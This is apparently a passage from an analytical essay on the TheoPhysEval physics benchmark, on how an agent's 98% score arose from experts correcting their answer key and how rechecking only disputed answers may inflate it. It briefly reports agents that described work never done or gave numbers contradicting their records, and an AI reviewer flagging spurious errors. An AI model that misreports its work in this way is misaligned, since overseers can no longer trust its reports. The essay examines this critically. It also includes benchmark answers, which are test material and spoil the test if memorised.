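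The prompt's wording is another possible source of disagreement. It places the branes at π/10 "from the vertical", but in Geng and colleagues' diagram the vertical points away from the boundary of the space, and they measure brane angles from the boundary. Taken literally, the prompt puts the branes at 2π/5, or about 1.26, from the boundary. This is well above the limit of 0.65, so the entropy would be constant from the beginning and there would be no Page time to calculate. The question makes sense only if the branes are π/10 from the boundary, and π/10 is also one of the sample angles in the earlier paper.

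### What each kind of check can find

Higher numerical precision exposes errors in how a program handles difficult points. The appendix to Geng and colleagues' paper contains an example. The time for a given surface through the horizon is the sum of a contribution from outside the horizon and one from inside. Each becomes infinite at the horizon, and the two infinities have to cancel. The printed formula for the surface's speed has an extra minus sign inside the horizon, which gives both contributions the same sign, so they cannot cancel. The paper's plot of area against time is finite, so the program that produced it evidently used the right sign.

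A contributor who copied the printed formula into a program and ran it once, stopping a small distance from the horizon, would get an ordinary-looking number. If they reran it with smaller distances, the time in the four-dimensional problem would increase by about 2.3 with each tenfold reduction, whereas a correct calculation would settle to a fixed value.

But precision doesn't help if the equations are wrong. The five-dimensional formulas that Gemini and GLM used also converge to a definite answer, and computing more digits only makes that answer look more trustworthy.

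Checking a limiting case is a better way to find a wrong equation, provided that the suspect term matters in the limit. In §10d, as the brane angle goes to zero, the Page time should grow without bound and the surface should meet the brane ever closer to the horizon. The same thing happens in five dimensions, so the five-dimensional formulas also pass this test. The initial area of the surface through the horizon is a better check. In four dimensions it is exactly zero after the infinite part is removed, so a program that prints 0.351 still contains five-dimensional formulas.

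A second method can catch mistakes that no limiting case reveals, if it doesn't start from the same faulty line. In §11a, adding the two equations only looks like a second method. The integrals for §10d are more independent of the shooting program, because they replace its differential equation with a conserved quantity. They would still give the wrong answer if the contributor had misunderstood the brane angle, since both methods take that angle as an input.

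The most useful check for misreadings is another solver who starts from the prompt and hasn't seen the contributor's notes. People who adapt their own published work are especially likely to fill in details from memory, and agents can make a similar mistake. On the realistic track, Opus failed the vortex problem (§1c) because it used the initial conditions from the related paper instead of those in the prompt. It got the problem right on the isolated track, where it couldn't look the paper up.

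If a question has more than one reasonable reading, the remedy is to fix the wording. The reviewers in Ansari and colleagues' audit repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions in CMT-Benchmark, typically by adding a missing boundary condition or specifying a convention.

Long calculations call for comparing intermediate results as well as final answers. In the electronic structure series, GLM made a sign error early on the realistic track, and the error spread through the linked problems. GLM failed all four problems on that track but passed all four on the isolated track. Comparing only the final numbers would show that every problem had gone wrong, but not that the failures had a single cause.

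A contributor rechecking a solution can often make this kind of comparison because an agent can write out its derivation. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right along with the final answer. For §11a, the contributor whose solution is missing k̃ would see x² − 2x + 3/4 in one solution and x² − 4x + 3/4 in the other. The contributor can then determine whether the coefficient should be 2 or 4 from the original equations, without relying on either solution.

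## The corrected scores and the other changes to the answer key

With the contributors' corrections to the answer key, Astra passed 49 of the 50 problems on the realistic track, several more than in the first grading. Chandra and colleagues give the final scores below. The 95% intervals are calculated from those scores.

| Agent | Realistic track | 95% interval | Isolated track | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
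| Astra | 49 | 90–99.6% | 46 | 81–97% |
| Opus | 46 | 81–97% | 46 | 81–97% |
| Gemini | 34 | 54–79% | 31 | 48–74% |
| DeepSeek | 27 | 40–67% | 25 | 37–63% |
| GLM | 21 | 29–56% | 26 | 39–65% |

Astra failed only one problem on the realistic track, §1b, which every other agent also failed. GLM scored higher without web access mostly because of the sign error that made it fail all four electronic structure problems on the realistic track. On the other 46 problems, GLM passed 21 with web access and 22 without.

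### How much one run can show

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error works badly near 100%. For 49 out of 50, it gives a range of 94% to 102%. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which stays within the possible values:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of problems passed, n is 50 and z is 1.96. Roughly speaking, the interval contains every true success rate that could easily have produced the observed score. An agent that solves 90% of such problems would occasionally get 49 out of 50, so the score doesn't rule out a true rate of 90%.

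The formula treats the problems as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. That is only approximately right, because some problems are closely related and the four in the electronic structure series build on one another. The formula also treats the answer key as correct.

Astra's lead over Opus is less secure than it appears from the scores. The two agents differed on only three realistic-track problems, §1c, §7a and §9a, and Astra passed all three. If the agents were equally good, three such differences would all favor the same agent one time in four. In §7a, a long calculation in quantum field theory, Opus repeatedly hit its output length limit and never gave a valid answer, though it solved the same problem on the isolated track. Over both tracks, Astra passed 95 of 100 attempts and Opus passed 92.

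More runs would have helped separate luck from ability. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark published a month later, counts three attempts at each of its 56 tasks for every combination of model and settings, or 168 in total. No combination passed more than 46. These low scores don't contradict Astra's 98%, because the tasks are much broader than those in TheoPhysEval. An agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out a study, and write a manuscript that is both correct and publishable.

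The whole TheoPhysEval evaluation, which ran five agents on two tracks, cost about $1,170 in model fees. Astra's realistic-track run accounted for $116 of that, or $2.33 per problem. Repeating that run a few times would have cost little, although each agent could take up to eight hours on a problem.

### Two prompts with more than one right answer

Besides correcting the experts' errors, Chandra and colleagues widened the answer key to accept the conventions they had seen the agents choose in §9a and §11d. An analysis of the results after the final runs had shown that the prompts for these sections left some conventions open.

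Widening the answer key differs from correcting an expert's mistake because it only adds acceptable values, so no agent can lose a pass. A correction replaces a wrong value, and an agent that made the same mistake as the expert would lose its pass. Widening the key is also not evidence that the expert calculated anything wrongly or that an agent did better than the expert.

Problem §9a is about a family of infinite series for π that comes from string theory. The prompt gives one version:

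π = 4 + Σₙ (1/n!) × [1/(n + λ) − 4/(2n + 1)] × ((2n + 1)²/(4(n + λ)) − n)ₙ₋₁,

where n runs from 1 to infinity and (a)ₖ means a(a + 1)(a + 2)…, with k factors. The number λ is adjustable. It doesn't affect the total, but it has a large effect on how quickly the series gets there. When λ is very large, the formula turns into the classic series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …), which is still wrong by about 0.09 at n = 10. With λ = 10.5, the value in the problem, the error at that point is only about 0.0000005.

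The agent must derive a second series by a method called subtraction. The simplest version subtracts from each term its value at a reference point, then adds back the known total of what was subtracted. The sum is still π, but the partial sums change. A more complex version also subtracts derivatives at the reference point. The prompt doesn't specify N, the number of levels of subtraction.

The graded answer has three parts: whether the new series converges faster than the old one, the error of the old series after ten terms, and the error of the new series after ten terms. The last part depends on N. With N = 1, the new series reaches only about 3.1408 at n = 10, an error of 0.0008. With N = 2, the correct error is different. The key now accepts both errors, and Chandra and colleagues recommend checking answers manually for any other N.

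"Ten terms" is also slightly ambiguous. If the initial 4 counts as the first term, the old series stops at n = 9 and its error is about 0.000008, or about sixteen times larger. The paper mentions only the choice of N.

Across both tracks, §9a is the only problem that Astra alone passed. According to Chandra and colleagues, Opus failed it both times because it drew the wrong conclusion about how fast a series converges, so the missing N was apparently not the cause. With N = 1, the old series is more than a thousand times more accurate at n = 10. Much further along, however, subtraction cancels the largest part of each term, so the terms of the new series eventually shrink faster. An agent that judged by the first ten terms could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that judged by the long run.

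Problem §11d concerns wormholes in a version of string theory's low-energy equations in which time is treated as another dimension of space. Six of the ten dimensions are curled up into a torus. The sizes and couplings of the resulting four-dimensional theory can vary, and each combination of values is a point in an abstract space called moduli space. A wormhole traces a path through this space. The agent must report the length available for the path, the critical length needed for a smooth wormhole, and the ratio of the wormhole's action to its charge. (The action is the quantity that determines how much the wormhole contributes in quantum theory.)

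The prompt doesn't specify how to measure distance in moduli space. In one common normalization, the critical length is π√(3/2), or about 3.85. Doubling the measure of squared distance multiplies every length by √2, so the critical length becomes about 5.44. The available length grows by the same factor, so the conclusion about whether a smooth wormhole exists doesn't change. The prompt also doesn't specify the unit of charge or the values of the moduli far from the wormhole, both of which can change the third number.

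Astra and Opus passed §11d on both tracks, and the other three agents failed it on both. Chandra and colleagues don't say which agents' answers led them to widen the key. Without the wider key, Astra's realistic-track score would have been 47 if it had needed that key for both §9a and §11d, and Opus would have lost at most one point.

### The equation nobody found

Problem §1b gives the agent a picture of a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be autonomous, meaning that time doesn't appear in it explicitly. It can have at most five terms and no derivatives higher than first order, and its coefficients must be round numbers between −1000 and 1000.

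This is an inverse problem. The contributor chose an equation and plotted its solution, which is routine numerical work. The agent has to work out the equation from the plot, and many different equations can produce curves that look the same. Chandra and colleagues point out that this gives the question's writer an advantage over whoever must answer it.

The contributor's equation is

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

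The equation contains fractional derivatives and a delay, which most people wouldn't expect in a differential equation. The fractional derivatives, D^(1/5) and D^(1/3), lie between the function itself (order 0) and its ordinary slope (order 1). An ordinary derivative depends only on the function's behavior at that moment, while the fractional derivatives here depend on all its values since time 0, with recent values counting more. The delay is the term f(t − 1), which uses the function's value one unit of time earlier.

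Because of the delay, the equation also needs values from before the start. The contributor set f to −1.1 from t = −1 up to 0, and to 0.000010073 at t = 0. During the first unit of time, the delayed term is therefore 500 × (−1.1) = −550, which exactly cancels the constant 550, so the curve stays close to zero. At t = 1, the delayed term starts to use the tiny values from after t = 0, so the cancellation ends and the slope jumps to about 550. From t = 2 onward, the delayed term is 500 times the values from the rising part of the curve.

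The prompt's rules allow this equation if one accepts the kinds of terms it contains. It has five terms, counting the slope on the left, all the coefficients are in range, and no derivative has an order above 1. But a solver who takes "differential equation" in its usual sense would never consider it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem might seem "unfair" from a strict point of view. They kept it because physicists often have to work out what process produced imprecise data, and sometimes have to drop an initial assumption.

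The contributor's equation also isn't the only solution. Others with similar coefficients fit the curve too, so the moderators couldn't reduce the problem to a number that a script could check. The prompt required agents to output the equation if they found one and 0 if none existed. Chandra and colleagues say they would have accepted any equation that gave a good visual fit. This loose standard could have caused arguments over borderline cases, but no agent produced an equation that met it.

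Astra wrote only about 3,000 tokens on §1b in the realistic track, at a cost of $0.42, the lowest of its 50 problems. A longer attempt might not have succeeded either. Opus's attempt cost $16.72 and DeepSeek's ran to about 275,000 tokens, and both also failed.

In a private chat session, separate from the graded runs, Astra came closer by guessing that the equation would need both fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the right parameters. After guessing the form, a solver still has to determine the two fractional orders, the length of the delay, the coefficients and the earlier values of f.

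Someone who considers §1b an improper question could leave it out. Astra's realistic-track score would then be 49 out of 49, with a 95% interval of about 93% to 100%.

### Astra's failures without web access

On the isolated track, Astra failed §1b again and also failed §1a, §1d and §7g. It wrongly rejected two of the last three as impossible to solve, but Chandra and colleagues don't say which two.

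Problem §1a is about air or water flowing over a flat plate. Small disturbances near the surface grow into streaks that lie side by side, and the agent must find the typical spacing of the strongest ones at a given height. Access to the literature seems to matter here, since Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek all passed with web access and failed without it. Opus passed both times, and GLM failed both times. Astra wrote about the same amount both times but took in several times as much text with web access, as one would expect if it was reading papers.

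Problem §1d changes the laws of electromagnetism slightly, so that a charged particle's own recent past exerts a force on it. An electron starts on a circular orbit the size of a hydrogen atom, and the agent must find the first three times at which the second derivative of its distance from the center is zero. The answers are in attoseconds (billionths of a billionth of a second), to four decimal places. The problem is hard to solve numerically mainly because the delay in the self-force is more than a million times shorter than one orbit, so a program that advances in steps as short as the delay needs over a million steps per orbit. Opus and DeepSeek both solved the problem without the web.

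In §7g, the agent receives two theories as diagrams with 12 nodes. Each node stands for a set of forces and carries a number, and the arrows between nodes stand for types of matter. An operation called Seiberg duality changes one node and the arrows around it, giving a theory that looks different but has the same physics at low energies. The agent must decide whether repeating this operation can turn one diagram into the other and, if so, find the fewest steps needed.

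Astra's attempt at §7g on the isolated track was unusually short, at about 5,000 tokens compared with 27,000 on the realistic track. That would fit Astra having decided early that the problem was impossible. Opus, Gemini and DeepSeek solved §7g without web access. Astra solved two larger puzzles of the same type, with 13 and 14 nodes, on both tracks, so it might well have passed §7g on a second try.

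## Whether rechecking only the disputed answers inflates the score

In a post on X that Tabarrok quotes, Raju describes the change in Astra's score in more detail than the paper does. He writes that Astra first scored "in the late eighties", with Opus close behind. When the team looked into the apparent mistakes, the models, especially Astra, kept responding that the experts' answers were wrong. Astra's score rose gradually as the experts found errors "buried deep inside their calculations".

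A score in the high eighties means 43 or 44 passes, so five or six answers changed from wrong to right. That count is approximate because the first grading may have used different runs from the final one, and one or two of the changes may have come from the wider conventions in §9a and §11d rather than an expert's mistake.

The team used Astra's answers to decide where to look, but the experts settled each case by going through their own derivations. Tabarrok therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. If the team had taken Astra's answers as the truth, Astra would have scored 50 out of 50.

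The result still shook the people involved. At a colloquium in September, Raju had reported that leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. Raju told Kagan-Kans about sleeping badly for a couple of nights after the final result, out of astonishment, excitement and fear. There will be no second version of the test, because "we've kind of hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Karch, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now gives Astra one of his old papers every day to check for errors he missed.

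It is still unclear whether 98% is the right figure. When an answer differed from the key, an expert looked at the problem again and the answer could become a pass, but there is no sign that anyone rechecked the answers that passed because they matched the key. If Astra and the contributor had the same wrong value in c of Astra's 49 passes, Astra's true score would be (49 − c)/50, which is 96% if c is 1, 94% if c is 2 and 88% if c is 5.

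### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this way of checking results discrepant analysis. *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) describes it as a widely used technique, applied for example to DNA-based tests for chlamydia. A new test may detect infections that the established test misses, so counting every disagreement as the new test's mistake would understate its accuracy. To avoid this, researchers run a third test only on the samples where the first two disagree, and correct the established test's results where the third test contradicts them.

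The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against measuring a diagnostic test's performance with results corrected by rechecking only the disputed cases. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, in which the third test, used to settle disagreements between the first two, is always right.

| | People | New test actually right | New test counted as right after the recheck |
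|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests agree (no recheck) | 211 | 204 | 211 |
| The tests disagree (recheck) | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 220 | 212 (96.4%) | 219 (99.5%) |

Before the recheck, the two tests agree on 95.9% of the people. The third test agrees with the new one in eight of the nine disputed cases, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But among the people on whom the two tests already agreed, both miss the condition in six who have it and find it in one who doesn't.

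The FDA points out that this procedure can never lower the agreement, so even replacing the third test with a coin toss would improve it. If the TheoPhysEval team had settled six disputes by tossing a coin, Astra would have gained three passes on average. In its guidance, the FDA calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a later review of the field, also reports that statisticians typically don't recommend it, because its estimates are biased.

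Rechecking only the disagreements is enough to show which of two yes-or-no tests is right more often. When the tests agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In the FDA's example, the nine rechecks show that the new test is correct for seven more people than the old one.

The same reasoning applies to the physicists' answers. If the corrections are sound, Astra was right and the original key wrong on at most five or six problems, and the reverse was true on one (§1b). Astra therefore did better than the original key by up to four or five problems, regardless of how many errors the two share. The 98%, however, depends directly on the number of shared errors.

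### How often two solvers make the same mistake

The danger is smaller for a physics test than in the medical example. A yes-or-no result can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong results for the same person always agree. But two people who make unrelated mistakes while calculating a four-digit number will nearly always get different numbers, and the expert checks the problems where answers disagree.

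Suppose the contributors are wrong on 10% of problems and Astra on 5%, and the mistakes are independent. Both are then wrong on 0.5% of problems, or an average of 0.25 problems in a set of 50. If the answers are yes or no, two wrong answers always match, so all of these errors would go unnoticed. If the answers are numbers and two wrong ones match one time in fifty, which is a high estimate, the expected number of unnoticed errors falls to 0.005.

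In a few problems, two solvers can more easily arrive at the same wrong value because the answer is a simple quantity, such as the central charge in §5a or the Chern number in §5d.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own papers, and on the realistic track the agents could look up the same paper. If its printed formula contains an error, or a factor that holds only for the original case, the contributor and the agents may both carry it into the new problem. Different agents in the test sometimes made the same mistake (§10d). Contributors who used AI tools on their own problems may also have picked up a model's mistake.

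Cutting off web access doesn't restore independence. The agents' scores changed little without it, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. A model that has memorized a faulty formula can repeat the error without looking anything up.

The number of hidden errors can be estimated from the number that came to light. Let s be the share of the contributors' errors that Astra reproduces exactly. If the rechecks exposed d errors, the expected number of hidden ones is

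c = d × s/(1 − s).

With d = 5, if Astra reproduced 10% of the contributors' errors, there would be about 0.6 hidden errors and its true score would be about 97%. If it reproduced 25%, there would be 1.7 hidden errors and the score would be about 95%. The score would fall to 88%, about where it started, only if Astra reproduced half of the contributors' errors.

The share is unlikely to be exactly zero. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol had received credit on some faulty questions, although many of the faults were probably in the wording. The audit also offers some reassurance about high scores. On the two benchmarks where the reviewers checked more than the model's failures, its corrected scores were still about 87%. Given four attempts at each of the 54 CritPt challenges the reviewers kept, it solved 94.4% of them at least once. A score of 98% for a newer model on a different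 set of problems is not wildly out of line with these results.

### If the experts already knew Astra's answer

The TheoPhysEval rechecks were probably not blind, unlike those in medical studies where a laboratory retests a sample without knowing the earlier results. According to Kagan-Kans, the team gave Astra the human-written solutions and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra answered that the mistakes were in the human solutions and identified them. The contributors may therefore have known which line to check and what number the correction was supposed to produce. The paper mentions only "closer examination and consultation with the experts", so it is unclear what each contributor saw.

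Knowing Astra's answer can affect a recheck. If it is exactly half the contributor's, the contributor will look for a missing factor of two and may stop at the first plausible place to put one. A contributor who doesn't know Astra's answer can't work toward it, and if their new calculation then matches it to four digits, the match is very unlikely to be chance. For a similar reason, the FDA recommends that researchers set up a new reference standard independently of the results of the test they are evaluating, ideally before they collect any samples.

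A mistake in a derivation is still a mistake even if an AI pointed it out. As a hypothetical example, suppose the contributor of problem §3a, about friction in a sheared fluid, had left out the 2 in the correct expression g = C₁ + 2C₀². With C₀ = 0.75 and C₁ = 0.25, g would be 0.8125 instead of 1.375, and the final answer would be 0.328 instead of 0.368.

Anyone can test the faulty formula against the problem statement, which gives the friction's initial rate of change as C₁, or 0.25. In the formula, that rate is g − 2C₀². With the wrong g, it equals −0.3125, so the friction would initially fall instead of rise. The test gives the same result whether the contributor, a colleague or Astra noticed the problem first.

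The test proves that the old answer was wrong, but the new one could be wrong too. How strongly its agreement with Astra supports it depends on how the contributor arrived at it. A contributor who corrects one line and repeats the rest of the original calculation has little freedom to choose the result. If the calculation contained a second error, the result would probably match neither the old key nor Astra's answer, so a match is good evidence even though the contributor knew what to expect. If the contributor adopted Astra's derivation instead, the two answers would match automatically. Raju's description of experts who found errors in their own calculations fits the first case better, but it doesn't cover every problem in detail.

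The other agents' answers provide a check that was closer to blind, because those agents worked from the prompts without hints. Across the two tracks, Opus passed every problem that Astra passed except §9a. So a second company's model independently reached an accepted answer on every problem with a corrected solution, except possibly §9a.

This agreement also makes a hidden error less likely in the problems that nobody rechecked, since Opus would usually have had to make the same mistake as Astra and the contributor. Agreement from Opus is weaker evidence than agreement from another human expert, because models trained on the same literature can share errors. Even so, it would be a strange coincidence if Opus and Astra had made the same mistake and the contributor had then "found" a matching error in a correct solution.

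The contributors also had little reason to give in too easily, since few people enjoy telling their colleagues that they got their own problem wrong. Karch's admission is the only one that Kagan-Kans reports by name. Kagan-Kans also discloses that OpenAI gives Karch an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free. That is relevant when Karch praises the product, but it is a poor explanation for why he would admit an error.

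### What Astra's insistence is worth

Raju's post emphasizes that the models insisted they were right. Insistence is evidence only to the extent that a model defends its right answers more often than its wrong ones. For example, a physicist might initially think Astra and the contributor are equally likely to be right. If Astra defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, its defense of an answer raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to only 51%. If it defended just 40% of its wrong answers, the chance would rise to 70%.

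Chandra and colleagues don't report these rates. Astra can be wrong without hesitation, as it was on the isolated track when it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. But the team's request included an expert's solution and was worded as though the error was Astra's, which made it easy for Astra to back down. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, other models often gave way to a false answer key. Keeping an answer under that kind of pressure is somewhat better evidence that it's right than sounding confident is.

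Agents' statements about their own work can be badly unreliable in longer tasks. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine leading agents each write 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions each paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most commonly because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records of its work. If an agent defends an answer by saying it confirmed the number with a second method, somebody should check that it did the second calculation.

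A dispute in November concerned 872 "major errors" that Casey Handmer announced after using Claude Opus 5.5 to check 659 astrophysics papers in detail. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argued that many of these were the AI's own mistakes, and that human experts could spot them quickly.

Durrett, a computer scientist, relied on the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, who examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first entry on Handmer's list concerns a 2015 paper on how a galaxy's mass is related to its heavy-element content. According to the entry, the paper's simulations match observations only because it mixes different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey, who had co-written one of the articles criticizing the paper, thought its claim of a match was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it, so it was not an error. The AI's proposed correction gave too much weight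 to a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid.

The model that produced that list also passed 46 of the 50 TheoPhysEval problems, so solving well-defined problems accurately evidently doesn't make a model a reliable critic of published papers. Many objections in a paper review also concern matters of judgment, such as which calibration to trust, and there may be no single line that is right or wrong. The TheoPhysEval disputes were about definite numbers, and the team changed the key only after the person who wrote the solution agreed that it contained an error.

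Karch's experience with his old papers also calls for caution. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. A reviewer who comments on every paper may be finding real errors in all of them, or may comment whether or not there are any. Kagan-Kans doesn't say how many of the comments Karch confirmed, and without that number it's unclear which is the case.

### A fairer procedure

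The main improvement would be to recheck some of the answers on which Astra and the contributors agreed. For medical tests, the FDA accepts a design in which researchers apply the reference standard to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimate for the sampling. In TheoPhysEval, the moderators could have mixed the disputed problems with a random sample of the others and asked experts to calculate each answer afresh. The experts would not have known which problems were in dispute, or seen Astra's answer or anyone else's, until they had committed to their own.

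Rechecking a small sample of the answers that matched the key would not reveal much. If 44 answers matched from the start and one of them is wrong, a random sample of ten has a 23% chance of including it, and a sample of 22 has a 50% chance. If all 22 were right, the moderators could rule out five or more hidden errors with 95% confidence, which would put Astra's true score at 90% or higher, provided that the earlier corrections were sound. They would have to recheck all 44 to rule out even a single hidden error.

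Ideally, someone other than the contributor would do the fresh calculation, because contributors can repeat their own misreading of a problem. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), an evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, had an independent laboratory retest each sample on which the new test and the established one disagreed. The laboratory used a third product and didn't know the earlier results. The study reports the retest results separately and doesn't use them to change the main figures. A physics benchmark could likewise publish the score against the original key next to the corrected score, so readers can see how much the rechecks contributed.

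The moderators could also look for hidden errors in the answers they already have, with little extra work. If Astra and a contributor share a wrong value, any agent that solved the problem correctly is marked wrong. Five agents on two tracks produced up to 500 answers. If two agents marked wrong on the same problem gave the same precise number, that problem would be worth rechecking. The search could also find ambiguous prompts, some of which Chandra and colleagues warn they may have missed.

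A public log of corrections would let outsiders judge the changes the team did make. For each problem, it would give the old and new values, the line with the error, and whether the contributor had seen the agent's answer before finding the error. It would also list every agent whose result changed, including any that lost a pass. It wouldn't need to name the contributors. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath is a precedent, although it covers a different kind of audit.

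Publishing solutions would make the problems less useful for testing future models, but this matters less now that Raju has ruled out a second version and Astra has nearly reached the maximum score. Chandra and colleagues also expect more solutions to appear in print anyway, as the one to §10a did after the experiments ended.

Rechecking the 44 undisputed answers too would not have been a huge amount of work. The 50 problems came from 32 contributors, so at about a day per problem, each contributor would have spent about a day and a half on average.
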